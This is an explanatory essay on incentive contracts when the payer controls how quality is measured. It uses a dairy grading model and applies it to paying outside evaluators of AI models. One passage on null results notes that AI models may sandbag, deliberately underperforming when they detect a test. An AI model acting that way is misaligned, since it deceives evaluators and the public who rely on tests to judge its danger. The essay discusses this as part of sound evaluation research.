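# Outcome-linked pay for evaluators when the payer controls how quality is measured

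## Who pays, who measures and what the payment is meant to buy

A dairy company buys milk from small farms and promises a higher price for better milk. Farmers cannot judge fat content by eye, so the company's own laboratory tests each delivery, and the company owes more when the laboratory reports a higher grade. Saenger, Torero and Qaim (2014), in *Impact of Third-party Contract Enforcement in Agricultural Markets*, studied contracts of this kind in Vietnam. In other settings, too, one party both pays for quality and measures it.

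In economics, the payer is called the principal, and whoever supplies the goods, work or evaluation is the agent. A dairy company that buys milk from a farmer, for example, can see the milk but not whether the farmer bought good feed or called the vet in time. Economists call this hidden effort. It creates moral hazard, which means that agents tend to take less care when they bear the whole burden of it and someone else gets most of the benefit but cannot observe the care. A flat price per litre does not remove that temptation. The usual remedy is outcome-linked payment, which depends on a measured result and not only on the work being done.

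To illustrate the remedy, suppose better feed costs a farmer $10 a week and raises the chance that the milk earns a top grade from 40% to 70%. A farmer who cares only about average income will buy the feed if the bonus for a top grade is more than about $33, because an extra 30% chance of $33 is worth about $10. This assumes that the laboratory reports the grade the milk earned. A farmer who doubts this will buy the feed only if the bonus is bigger, and one who expects a low grade regardless of the milk's quality has no reason to buy it.

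### Grading goods and buying a measurement

In the dairy case, the payer grades something a supplier has made. In other cases, a client pays an outsider to do the measuring. For example, a company hires accountants to audit its books, a bond issuer pays an agency for a credit rating, or an AI developer asks a testing organisation whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. The outsider in each case is an evaluator whose product is a report.

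Both relations involve hidden effort, but lessons from one don't carry over directly to the other because the payer's interest differs. A dairy company saves money when its laboratory reports poor milk, so the farmer risks receiving too low a grade. A developer that pays for a test of its own model usually gains from a reassuring report, even if the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the findings, so the public risks reading a report that is too favorable.

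The developer's interest is mixed. A company that wants to fix flaws before release needs to know about them, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and bring in expertise. A developer could benefit from the expertise even if nobody else saw the results, but confirmation is useful only if other people believe it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists these people as users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Most of them have no part in the contract.

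A government or a common fund, rather than the developer, could pay the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund. Either payer has less to gain than the developer from a reassuring result, though it still cannot see how hard the evaluator worked.

As part of implementing a voluntary accord with the White House, six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no agreed rule for how to pay these auditors, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed funding among the questions that the push for outside evaluators had left unanswered.

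Such an auditor sells information, and its quality is harder to judge than the quality of milk. A second laboratory can test milk from the same churn and should get nearly the same number. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI model can give different outputs to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence, and a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Evaluators also often cannot inspect how a model reaches its answers. How much access they get shapes their whole method, so two competent teams with different access may produce reports that are hard to compare.

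The null result, a report that a test found no problem, is the most difficult case. An evaluator who searched for three weeks and one who gave up after an afternoon can both report "we found no dangerous capability", and a client who reads only that sentence cannot tell them apart. AI models make this harder because they may be capable of more than they show under casual questioning. A test understates the danger if it skimps on elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. Some models may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose when they detect a test. OpenAI gave several outside organisations access to its models' written reasoning partly so that they could look for sandbagging.

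Measurement effort is the time, skill, computing and care that an evaluator puts into getting a result right. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises work by a French government institute that treats time, computing, access and expertise as the resources evaluators have to ration. Readers of a report seldom learn how evaluators rationed them. After a security incident in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI with six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers disclosed that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. They rated the agents' judgment as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

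### Three ways to pay an evaluator

A fixed fee does not depend on what the evaluator reports or how accurate the report proves to be. OpenAI describes an arrangement of this type in which it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and none of it depends on the results. Some assessors decline it.

Finding-linked payment depends on what the evaluator reports. For example, a developer might pay a testing firm a bonus for concluding that a model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, which gives the firm a reason to stop looking for evidence that it can. Or the developer might pay a bonus for every working jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. This gives the firm a reason to keep looking and perhaps to pass off trivial flaws as serious ones, since an honest null result earns nothing extra, however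 much work went into it.

Accuracy-linked payment depends on how well the report matches a later or independent check. A client might hold back a third of the fee until a backcheck, in which an independent team repeats a sample of the tests, produces similar results. Or the client might arrange for planted items, such as twenty hidden faults in a model, and pay according to how many the evaluator finds. Under accuracy-linked payment, a null result can earn the full fee if it survives the check. The check itself is the weak spot. If the client plants the faults, keeps the list and announces the score, the evaluator, like the dairy farmer, is paid according to a measurement that the payer controls.

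Finding-linked and accuracy-linked pay are both forms of outcome-linked payment, while a fixed fee formally is not. But the client also decides whom to hire next time, and an evaluator who expects that decision to depend on the tone of the last report faces something close to finding-linked pay, even under a fixed-fee contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, on what evaluators had been telling her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

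Access can influence an evaluator as money does, because even an evaluator that refuses payment needs a model to test. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no fees from AI companies but uses their products without paying for all the computing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that this arrangement, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

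The law has so far left the form of pay open. One of the two California laws, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids an auditor to take on a covered audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. A bonus for a clean report seems hard to reconcile with that rule, but the law does not mention bonuses or specify whether pay may depend on accuracy.

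### Where a payer can control the measurement

Measurement is payer-controlled when the payer takes, chooses, interprets or can withhold the measurement that sets the pay. Owning the laboratory is the most obvious way to do this, but a payer can control any of seven points between the first decision to measure and the final payment, and controlling one or two may be enough.

- *Choice of instrument.* The dairy picks the testing machine and calibrates it. In AI testing the instrument is a set of tasks plus the people who run them, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has already picked.
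- *Sampling.* Somebody decides which churn to draw from, or how many times to run a test. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* imagines the rush before a model launch: a team plans ten trials, three turn out to be invalid, and the company reports results over five instead of rerunning everything. Whoever picks the five can flatter the average without meaning to.
- *Scope.* A payer can have one property measured and leave out another. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become in hostile hands, it asked outside assessors to review its own experiments and not to run similar ones. OpenAI's reason was that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for such work. That may well be right, but the assessors were then checking a method that the developer had designed.
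- *Timing.* Milk tested after a day in the sun gets a worse grade. An evaluator with too few days gets a thinner result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four, NPR reports, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.
- *Interpretation.* A reading has to become a grade. The dairy decides how to round a borderline fat content. OpenAI judges test results against the risk levels in its own safety policy, and in the gpt-oss review it also decided which of the assessors' recommendations to adopt, giving its reasons for those it turned down.
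- *Disclosure.* A laboratory can keep its readings to itself. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to submit work for written approval before publication, which the company says it uses to protect confidential information and check facts. The excerpts also class the terms of the agreement as confidential. A reader who finds no criticism in a published report may have no means of knowing whether there was any to begin with.
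- *Acceptance.* Finally, somebody decides whether the work is complete and the money due. The dairy can turn a delivery away as spoiled. A client can send a report back for more work, or refuse to count a reported flaw as a flaw.

Payers often have legitimate reasons for controlling how quality is measured. Testing milk in a laboratory at the dairy is cheap and quick. An AI developer has trade secrets to protect, and some test results would be useful to attackers. The Canadian AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive details of tests on weapons and hacking. However, the agent may be unable to tell a legitimate reason from a self-serving one. A farmer who cannot verify the tests may cut back on feed even if the dairy reports the results honestly.

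A contract could promise an honest grade, but a court can enforce that promise only if the grade is verifiable, meaning that the court or another outsider can check it. A milk grade can be verified fairly cheaply if someone seals a second sample at collection and keeps it cold. An AI evaluation is harder to verify because the developer may have changed the model since the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Anyone rerunning the test would also need the original version of the model and the same access to it, and would normally have to ask the developer for both.

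## Why a quality bonus loses force when the payer reports the quality

Suppose a farmer chooses how much effort, e, to put into the quality of the milk, q. Each unit of effort raises quality by one point on average, but weather, illness in the herd and small testing errors push the result up or down:

q = e + noise

The noise averages out to zero. Effort costs the farmer c·e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before, as it would if the farmer made the cheapest improvements first. The dairy pays a + b·r, where a is a fixed sum, r is the quality the dairy reports and b is the bonus per reported point. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) uses a model of this form and warns against reading "effort" too literally. The agent could equally be a lawyer serving a client or a doctor treating a patient.

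If the dairy reports honestly, r equals q. One more unit of effort then earns the farmer b on average and costs about c·e, so the farmer adds effort until the two are equal, at e = b/c. With a bonus of $100 a point and c = 10, effort is 10. The bonus averages $1,000, the effort costs $500, and the farmer keeps $500 plus the fixed sum. The fixed sum doesn't affect effort. It only divides the gains between the two sides, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, though it can determine whether the farmer signs.

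One reason to pay the same amount for every point, rather than a lump sum for reaching a target, is that agents can exploit more complicated schemes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) argue in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. Holmstrom gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Once the target is met or out of reach, the salesperson may push sales into the next month to get a head start. A flat rate per sale removes the reason to do so.

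Noise doesn't change b/c, but it makes the farmer's income uncertain. A farmer who dislikes risk wants compensation for it, and the dairy ends up bearing that cost. Let p be the value of a quality point to the dairy, σ² the variance of the noise and ρ the strength of the farmer's dislike of risk. The bonus that gives the two sides the largest joint gain is

b = p / (1 + ρcσ²)

If measurement has no noise or the farmer is indifferent to risk, the best bonus is the full value of the point. If ρcσ² equals 1, the best bonus is half that, so a dairy that values a point at $200 would offer $100. The best bonus shrinks as measurement gets noisier, but Holmstrom (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that any additional information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

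These results assume that the payer pays according to the actual measurement. Economists who worry about manipulation usually mean manipulation by the agent. Holmström's main example is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose branch staff opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales goals. When the payer reports the quality, the farmer has to worry about manipulation by the dairy.

### Proportional and flat discounts

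Suppose the dairy reports

r = γq − λ

Here γ is the share of each extra quality point that appears in the report, and λ is the number of points the dairy subtracts from every delivery's score. An honest dairy has γ = 1 and λ = 0. If a laboratory compresses its scale, so that much better milk scores only slightly higher, γ is below 1. If a machine reads three points low on every delivery, λ is 3.

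The farmer now expects to gain a + b(γe − λ) − c·e²/2. An extra unit of effort earns γb where it used to earn b, so the farmer stops at

e = γb/c

The flat deduction λ drops out because it costs the farmer the same amount, bλ, at every level of effort. With a bonus of $100, c = 10 and no fixed pay, the averages are as follows.

| How the dairy reports | Effort | Reported quality | Bonus | Cost of effort | Farmer keeps |
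|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 10 | 10 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 60% of each point | 6 | 3.6 | $360 | $180 | $180 |
| 3 points off every delivery | 10 | 7 | $700 | $500 | $200 |

The proportional discount cuts the farmer's effort by four units, while the flat deduction takes $300 from the farmer without changing effort. If the farmer could earn $300 by spending the time on something else, either kind of discount would make the contract not worth signing.

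An extra $300 of fixed pay would make up for the flat deduction, but no amount of fixed pay would restore the four units of effort lost to the proportional discount. Restoring them would take a bonus of about $167 a point, and that would work only if the dairy kept reporting 60% of each point after the bonus rose.

A flat deduction can still affect effort when pay jumps at a grade boundary. A three-point deduction may put the top grade out of reach for one farmer, who then stops trying. Another farmer, whose milk used to clear the boundary comfortably, may have to work harder to stay above it.

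A flat deduction also matters more once the farmer can change the quantity of milk. Saenger and colleagues model a farmer who chooses both the quantity and the quality of milk. When a dairy pays a + b·r for each litre, a flat deduction lowers the price of every litre, which gives the farmer a reason to keep fewer cows or feed them less. Quality may then fall too. A cooling tank, for example, costs the same whether it protects 50 litres or 100, so it is a worse investment for a farmer who produces less. If the farmer sells y litres and the cost of quality doesn't depend on y, the best effort is γby/c. The deduction λ doesn't appear in that formula, but it lowers effort by reducing y.

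### What the payer gains from a low report

So far the dairy's discount has been fixed, but a dairy that can report whatever it likes will choose the discount that suits it. Suppose the two sides deal only once and no outsider can check the milk. By the time the laboratory tests the milk, the farmer has already bought the feed and made the delivery, and the dairy's report can't change either. Each point the dairy leaves off the report saves it $100, so its cheapest report is the lowest one the scale allows.

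The farmer can work this out before buying the feed. If the report will be the lowest possible whatever the milk is like, then γ is zero and the bonus motivates no effort. Holmström's informativeness principle also implies this, since a signal is worth adding to a contract only if it gives extra information about what the agent did, and a report that would be the same for good and bad milk gives none.

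Both sides lose from this. If a quality point is worth $200 to the dairy, honest reporting would have given it milk with $2,000 of added quality for a $1,000 bonus, and the farmer would have kept $500. Instead, neither gets anything from the bonus scheme. The dairy would gain by committing to honest reporting before the farmer starts work, even though it would gain after delivery from being free to underreport.

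Rewriting the contract doesn't help much as long as money moves only between the dairy and the farmer. To remove the dairy's reason to understate quality, the contract must make it pay the same total whatever it reports. But if the farmer receives all of that total, the farmer's pay no longer depends on the report, so there is no bonus. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, traces this argument back to work from 1984. The usual conclusion is that some money has to go to a third party or be wasted when the report is bad. Lang found an exception in which bad reports trigger a lottery instead, which can work if the agent dislikes risk more than the payer does. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (Macleod, 2003), pay under even the best available contract differs less between good and bad performance than it would if an outsider could verify the measure.

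Effort collapses completely only if the payer has no reason to limit false reports. In *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias*, Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025) study a supervisor who rates an employee once and has two reasons for restraint. First, a convincing false report takes work, which increases with the square of the distortion. If this were the only restraint, the supervisor would deduct the same number of points from every rating, and doubling the bonus would double the deduction. The employee would still make an effort but would want more fixed pay before signing.

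The other restraint is that the supervisor dislikes giving a rating far from the effort they expected. This weakens the incentive. A supervisor who expected 10 and saw 14 suspects a fluke and pulls the rating back towards 10, so the employee gets only part of the credit for doing better. If ψ measures the strength of this dislike, the rating moves by 1/(1 + 2ψ) for each point the supervisor observes. When ψ is one third, this is 0.6, the proportional discount in the table. Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger found that the supervisor also sets a lower bonus in anticipation of all this, and that the employee works less than with an objective measure.

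### Why a larger bonus can backfire

If farmers put in less effort because they expect credit for only 60% of each point, the dairy could try raising the bonus. At $200 a point and a γ of 0.6, effort would be 12. But the larger bonus also doubles what the dairy saves by leaving a point off, and farmers can see that.

Suppose farmers cannot tell many dairies apart, and each dairy would falsely report zero quality if the saving outweighed the trouble and guilt of lying. 60% would stay honest if lying saved them $600, but only 25% would if it saved them $1,000. With a bonus of $100 per point of quality, a farmer who expects honesty 60% of the time supplies 0.6 × 100/10, or 6, units of effort, and a dairy that reports zero saves $600. With a bonus of $200 per point, the farmer expects honesty only 25% of the time and supplies 0.25 × 200/10, or 5, units, and a dairy that reports zero saves $1,000.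 Doubling the bonus therefore lowers effort from 6 to 5, and an honest dairy pays $1,000 for five points of quality instead of $600 for six.

These numbers are made up, and a larger bonus doesn't necessarily reduce effort. Effort depends on γ times b, so doubling the bonus reduces effort only if γ falls by more than half. In Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger's model, the proportional discount doesn't depend on the bonus, and a larger bonus still increases effort, though it also increases the flat deduction. The risk that a larger bonus reduces effort is greatest when the payer can get away with a small lie but is unlikely to resist a large saving, and the agent knows this.

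### An honest payer whom nobody believes

In the example with a $100 bonus, 60 per cent of the dairies report every point, yet they still get 6 units of effort instead of 10. The farmer chooses effort before seeing the report, so effort depends on the γ the farmer expects, whatever the dairy would actually have done. An honest dairy earns $600 from the arrangement, $400 less than if farmers had believed it, because they can't tell it apart from dairies that don't report every point.

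A dishonest dairy that farmers trust gets the full 10 units of effort and then pays no bonus, at least once. Since honest and dishonest dairies would both gain from being trusted, and promising to report honestly is free, both will promise it, and the farmer learns very little from the promise. As Barzel (1982) writes in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, "Convincing others of one's integrity is a costly activity".

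The farmer doesn't learn much from a single payslip either. If the dairy reports a quality of 7 after the farmer puts in 10 units of effort, it may have lowered the score by three points, or a cow may have been ill.

An AI developer that pays an evaluator for finding planted faults can run into the same problem. An evaluator who suspects that the developer will reject valid finds has little reason to search longer, even if the developer would have counted every one. A null result then comes from a less thorough search than readers would expect from the size of the bonus.

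### Which side should measure

Farmers could measure the quality instead, but they have the opposite temptation. *Measurement As a Contracting Problem*, a set of teaching notes from Clemson Economics, points out that sellers gain by recording more quality than they delivered.

Barzel approached the question through the cost of measuring. Buyers who pick through a bin of unsorted oranges handle many of them repeatedly, whereas a seller who sorts them first measures each one once. So if measuring costs both sides the same, competition pushes sellers to sort just finely enough that buyers stop sorting for themselves. The main exception is a product whose faults show up in use. The owner of a new car finds its defects by driving it, so the manufacturer offers a warranty and leaves much of the inspection to the owner. In the dairy case, measuring is also cheaper for the buyer, because one laboratory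 can test the milk of many farmers.

But the other side may not believe the party that can measure most cheaply. Barzel notes that both sides want some verification, since the seller fears giving up too much and the buyer fears receiving too little. Quick checks are easy to defeat, because a shopkeeper can chill only the beer bottles within easy reach and a rope maker can strengthen only the exposed end.

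Verification may be worth a lot even when it produces the same number as before. When farmers believe the dairy, effort of 10 creates $2,000 of value at a cost of $500, a joint gain of $1,500. When they expect 60% of each point, effort of 6 creates $1,200 at a cost of $180, a joint gain of $1,020. The two sides could therefore benefit from paying up to $480 for a trusted measurement, although an honest dairy's laboratory was already producing accurate results for less. A comparison of testing costs alone would make the outside laboratory look wasteful because it leaves out the value of the farmers' extra effort.

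Barzel (2000) observes in *The Role of Contract in Quality Assurance* that buyers measure a product cheaply by using it, but outsiders often can't verify what they found, so the measurement may be useless in court. In *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, Barzel (2005) says that long-term relationships can run on such subjective judgments, and that most agreements combine them with guarantees that the state enforces.

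The timing of control matters as well as who has it. Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023), in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, study the reverse of the dairy case: the agent chooses the performance measure but must commit to it before the payer offers a contract. To put numbers on their simplest example, suppose a project is worth $100 if it succeeds. It always succeeds if the worker makes an effort that costs them $10, and half the time otherwise. With an accurate measure, a $20 bonus is enough to secure the effort, so the worker comes out $10 ahead and the payer $80 ahead. If the worker instead chooses a measure that also reports success in 60% of failures, slacking becomes more attractive and the payer has to raise the bonus to $50. The worker still makes the effort and the total gain is still $90, but the worker now gets $40 of it and the payer $50.

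The worker has used control over the measure to take a larger share, without any value being lost. This works only because the worker can't change the measure later. A dairy that picked a harsh testing machine before signing, and could not adjust it afterwards, would likewise be offering known terms that a farmer could accept or refuse. Effort collapses because of choices the dairy can still make after delivery, such as how to interpret a reading, whether to disclose it and whether to accept the milk.

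### What the model leaves out

"No effort" in the one-off case means no effort beyond what the farmer would make without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model allows for workers who enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. Suppose pride alone would lead a farmer to supply 4 units of effort, and the farmer dislikes only effort above that level. Total effort is then 14 with honest reports, 10 when the farmer expects 60% of each point, and 4 when the farmer expects the lowest report every time. In the last case the bonus adds nothing, but the farmer's work still has value. A professional evaluator might similarly do careful work for a client whose scoring looks unfair. But an unfair score may also hurt beyond the lost pay. In Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger's model, the employee feels a rating below his or her true effort as an undeserved reproach.

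The model also treats quality as a single number. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an agent has several tasks and the payer can measure only some of them, a strong bonus can draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. A weaker bonus draws less effort away from the unmeasured tasks, and a fixed wage may be better than either a bonus based on honest reports or one the evaluator discounts.

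Finally, the dairy and the farmer in the model meet only once. A real dairy also needs milk next month, and a farmer who feels cheated may sell to someone else. How much that restrains the dairy depends on how much it values future milk and whether its farmers can tell when it cheats them.

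## What can make the payer's own measurement believable

The farmer in the earlier example will spend $10 a week on better feed if a top grade reliably brings a bonus of about $33, because the feed raises the chance of a top grade from 40% to 70%. Suppose a top-grade delivery is worth $100 more to the dairy than an ordinary one. The feed then adds an average of $30 a week to the value of the milk, a net gain of $20 a week.

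### When the dairy has future trade to lose

Some farmers own a testing kit and can see the grade as well as the dairy can, although no court would accept the kit's reading. The dairy can promise such a farmer a bonus and then refuse to pay, but only once if the farmer responds by no longer buying the feed. Economists use the term "relational contract" for a promise that holds because both sides value their future dealings.

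By cheating, the dairy saves one bonus. By paying, it keeps the weekly gain from next week onwards. If S is that gain and δ is the value today of a dollar due next week, the future gains are worth

δS + δ²S + δ³S + … = δS/(1 − δ)

This is the largest bonus the dairy can credibly promise. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) derives this limit in a general form. With a gain of $20 a week, the limit is $180 when δ is 0.9 and $20 when δ is 0.5. A bonus of $33 needs a δ of at least 0.625.

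When δ is 0.5, the dairy can't credibly promise $20 instead. A $20 bonus doesn't cover the cost of the feed, and without the feed there is no weekly gain to protect, so the dairy would break that promise too. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found a similar sudden drop in the credible bonus in a model where effort can vary smoothly. In their example, a firm that discounts the future at 5% per period can promise the worker a bonus equal to the full value of a success. At 7% it can promise 89% of that value, and at 10% nothing. A smaller bonus leads to less effort, which reduces the future profit that made the bonus credible.

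The discount factor δ reflects the chance that trade will end, as well as interest. If there is a 10% chance each week that trade will end for some unrelated reason, δ can't be above 0.9. A known final date is worse, because the dairy has no reason to pay in the last week. The farmer therefore won't buy feed that week, so the dairy has nothing to lose by not paying the week before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first delivery.

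The limit is based on the whole $20, including any part that goes to the farmer. If the plain price of milk stays the same, the dairy pays an average of $23 a week in bonuses for $30 of extra value and keeps less than $7. It would then honour a $33 bonus only if δ were at least 0.83. Cutting the plain price by about $13 a week would give the dairy the entire $20, so it would have more to lose by cheating.

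All this assumes that the farmer knows how much the dairy values the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) studies a payer who privately knows how good its alternatives are. If that payer sets the terms, it wants to understate its alternatives so that the agent will believe its promise of strong incentives, which it then breaks. A dairy with a second supplier lined up has the same reason to tell the farmer that it couldn't manage without this milk.

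Baker and colleagues point out that a series of farmers who each sell to the dairy once can restrain it as well as one long-term supplier can, provided that each farmer learns how it treated the earlier ones. An AI developer that hires a different evaluator for every model could be held to its promises in the same way, but confidential contracts make it harder for evaluators to learn how it treated their predecessors.

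If all the farmers withdraw when the dairy cheats one of them, the dairy loses everyone's trade for the sake of one unpaid bonus. It might then cheat everyone at once. With 100 identical farmers, it would save 100 bonuses and lose 100 farmers' trade, so the largest credible bonus per farmer is the same as if each farmer acted alone. A joint promise helps more when the relationships differ, because the risk of losing a farmer whose trade is very valuable can make the dairy's promise to a less valuable farmer credible. Levin, in separate work on promises to a whole workforce, notes that a joint promise may motivate people more but is also harder to change.

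### Why keep the payer's judgement at all

A court can't check the dairy's judgement, but paying only for things a court can check can also cause problems. Baker and colleagues collected cases where firms did that and regretted it. Division managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next, so they shifted shipment dates and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and some mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

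In Baker and colleagues' model, effort sometimes raises the objective measure without benefiting the firm, and sometimes benefits the firm without raising the measure. The worker knows which case applies, but the firm doesn't. Let v be the variance of the measure's response to effort, scaled so that the average response is 1. If the firm can use only the objective measure, the best bonus is 1/(1 + v) of the full value of a success, or half when v is 1. A manager who can see what the worker contributed can add a discretionary bonus for it and rely less on the distorted measure. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of their cooperation, innovation and dependability.

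The same argument applies to an evaluator paid per reported flaw. Paying more for flaws the client judges serious would discourage the evaluator from padding the list with trivial ones, if the evaluator trusts the client to judge fairly.

Objective measures can also weaken that trust. In one numerical example from Baker and colleagues, a firm with no objective measure can credibly promise a discretionary bonus of about 69% of the value of a success. Adding a poor objective measure can raise this to about 74%, because the relationship becomes more profitable and the firm has more to lose. But as the measure improves further, the firm has less reason to keep its word, because it could do fairly well with the measure alone after losing the worker's trust. Once the measure would justify a bonus of 52% on its own, the firm can't credibly promise any discretionary bonus, and its profit is less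 than half of what it was with the poor measure. An outside test that captures much but not all of what matters can therefore leave both sides worse off than a cruder test would.

### When only the dairy can see the quality

A farmer without a testing kit can't tell whether a low grade reflects cheating or bad luck. If the farmer stops buying the feed after every low grade, an honest dairy suffers along with a dishonest one.

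The dairy could set aside $33 a week and pay it to the farmer after a top grade, or to charity otherwise. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2007) analyses schemes of this kind, and an earlier version of the paper mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the money away. Because the dairy pays $33 whatever it reports, lying no longer saves it money, so the farmer can trust the grade and buys the feed. But even with the feed, the milk misses the top grade in 30% of weeks, so an average of $10 a week goes to charity, which is half of the gain from the feed.

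This waste explains Macleod's finding that pay varies less under subjective evaluation. The two sides may have to give away every dollar of difference between the pay for good and bad reports, so they do best to reserve the penalty for the result that most strongly suggests low effort. In one of Lang's settings, where the agent has no idea how the payer will judge the work, only the worst grade lowers the value of the agent's pay, so the top nine grades on a ten-point scale would all pay the same.

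The two sides can reduce the waste further by reviewing several weeks together. Suppose the dairy grades four deliveries but keeps the grades to itself until the end of the month, and gives money to charity only if all four missed the top grade. A farmer who bought the feed every week has a 0.3⁴ chance of this, or 0.81%. Skipping the feed once doubles the chance to 1.62%. To make that extra 0.81% outweigh the $10 saved on feed, the amount at stake has to be about $1,235. The charity gets 0.81% of $1,235 on average, which is again $10, but now once a month and not every week. The general formula, ignoring interest, is

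amount at stake = c / [(p − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

where c is the cost of effort, p and q are the chances of a good result with and without it, and n is the number of deliveries under review. The average waste is c(1 − p)/(p − q), however long the review.

The scheme requires the dairy to withhold the weekly grades until the end of the month. If the farmer learned after the first week that the milk had earned a top grade, the penalty could no longer apply that month and the farmer would stop buying feed. The dairy also can't impose the penalty for three bad weeks out of four, because that would weaken the farmer's incentive. As Fuchs explains, penalising a record that includes a success rewards shirking in the successful week.

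The amount at stake soon becomes absurd, reaching about $1.7 million for a ten-week review, all to get a farmer to spend $10 a week. A dairy and a farmer who trade indefinitely can use the future gain from the feed in place of the charity. In Fuchs' scheme for this case, the farmer gets a constant premium and no feedback. At each review, the dairy may drop the farmer from the scheme if every delivery since the previous review fell short. The premium equals the full value the feed adds, here $30 a week, so the dairy neither gains nor loses by dropping anyone and has no reason to lie.

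Reviews can be longer when there is more future gain to destroy. In the feed example, when δ is 0.9, reviews can last at most two weeks, and the threat wastes 26% of the gain. When δ is 0.99, four-week reviews work and the waste falls to 13%. In Macleod's one-off model, bonuses do better than the threat of dismissal, but Fuchs showed that in a relationship with no fixed end, a constant wage with the threat of dismissal can match any other contract.

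A more basic weakness of giving money away is that neither the dairy nor the farmer wants to do it when the time comes. After a low grade, both would be better off if the dairy paid the farmer $10 to forget about the charity and kept the other $23. But if the dairy expects the farmer to accept, it saves $23 by reporting a low grade, so the farmer stops believing the grades. The scheme fails unless the charity or someone else can enforce the charity's claim. Lang also quotes two earlier papers that doubted whether firms use payments to outsiders much in practice. Macleod meant the destroyed money partly as shorthand for conflict. People who feel unfairly judged quit or work badly for a while, which hurts the payer too.

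### Sharing a fixed pool

A dairy that buys from two farmers could give the money it withholds from one to the other instead of to charity. It commits to paying out a fixed pool every week, which a court can check from the bank records, and decides only how to divide it. If only one farmer's milk earns the top grade, that farmer gets the whole pool, and if both earn the same grade, they split it equally. Lang traces such tournaments to work by Carmichael and Malcomson in the 1980s.

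Suppose the other farmer buys the feed. A farmer who also buys it gets half of the pool on average, and one who doesn't gets 35%. For that 15-point difference to cover the $10 cost of the feed, the pool has to be about $67, or $33 per farmer. That is the same amount per farmer as in the charity scheme, but none of it leaves the group. The dairy would probably lower the plain price of milk to recover some of the cost. Comparing farmers also helps when they face the same weather, because a heatwave that spoils everybody's milk doesn't change who did better.

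The dairy pays the same whoever wins, so it has no reason to understate quality overall, but it also has no financial reason to pick the right winner. A small bribe or a family tie could decide who wins. If both farmers expect the manager's cousin to win every week, neither has a reason to buy the feed.

The farmers can also collude. If both skip the feed, each still gets an average of $33 a week and saves $10. With a pool slightly above $67, each would gain by secretly buying the feed, so the agreement is unlikely to hold if they deal for only one week. It may hold if they expect to share many more pools, because repeated dealing makes the farmers' promises to each other more credible, just as it does the dairy's promise to them. Collusion gets harder as the number of farmers grows, but the pool must be designed carefully so that each farmer still has a reason to try.

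A client could pay several testing firms from a fixed pool to search the same AI model for planted faults. Rejecting a valid find would then save the client no money, because it would owe that money to another firm. But the client would still care how the report affects its reputation or launch date. If it wants a reassuring public report, it could give a larger share of the pool to whichever firm writes one.

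### Paying with a gamble

Lang's lottery keeps all the money between the payer and the agent. The farmer gets a sure payment after a good grade and a gamble with the same average cost to the dairy after a bad one, so the dairy gains nothing from a false report. The farmer dislikes risk more than the dairy does and values the gamble less than the sure payment, so the farmer still has a reason to avoid a bad grade.

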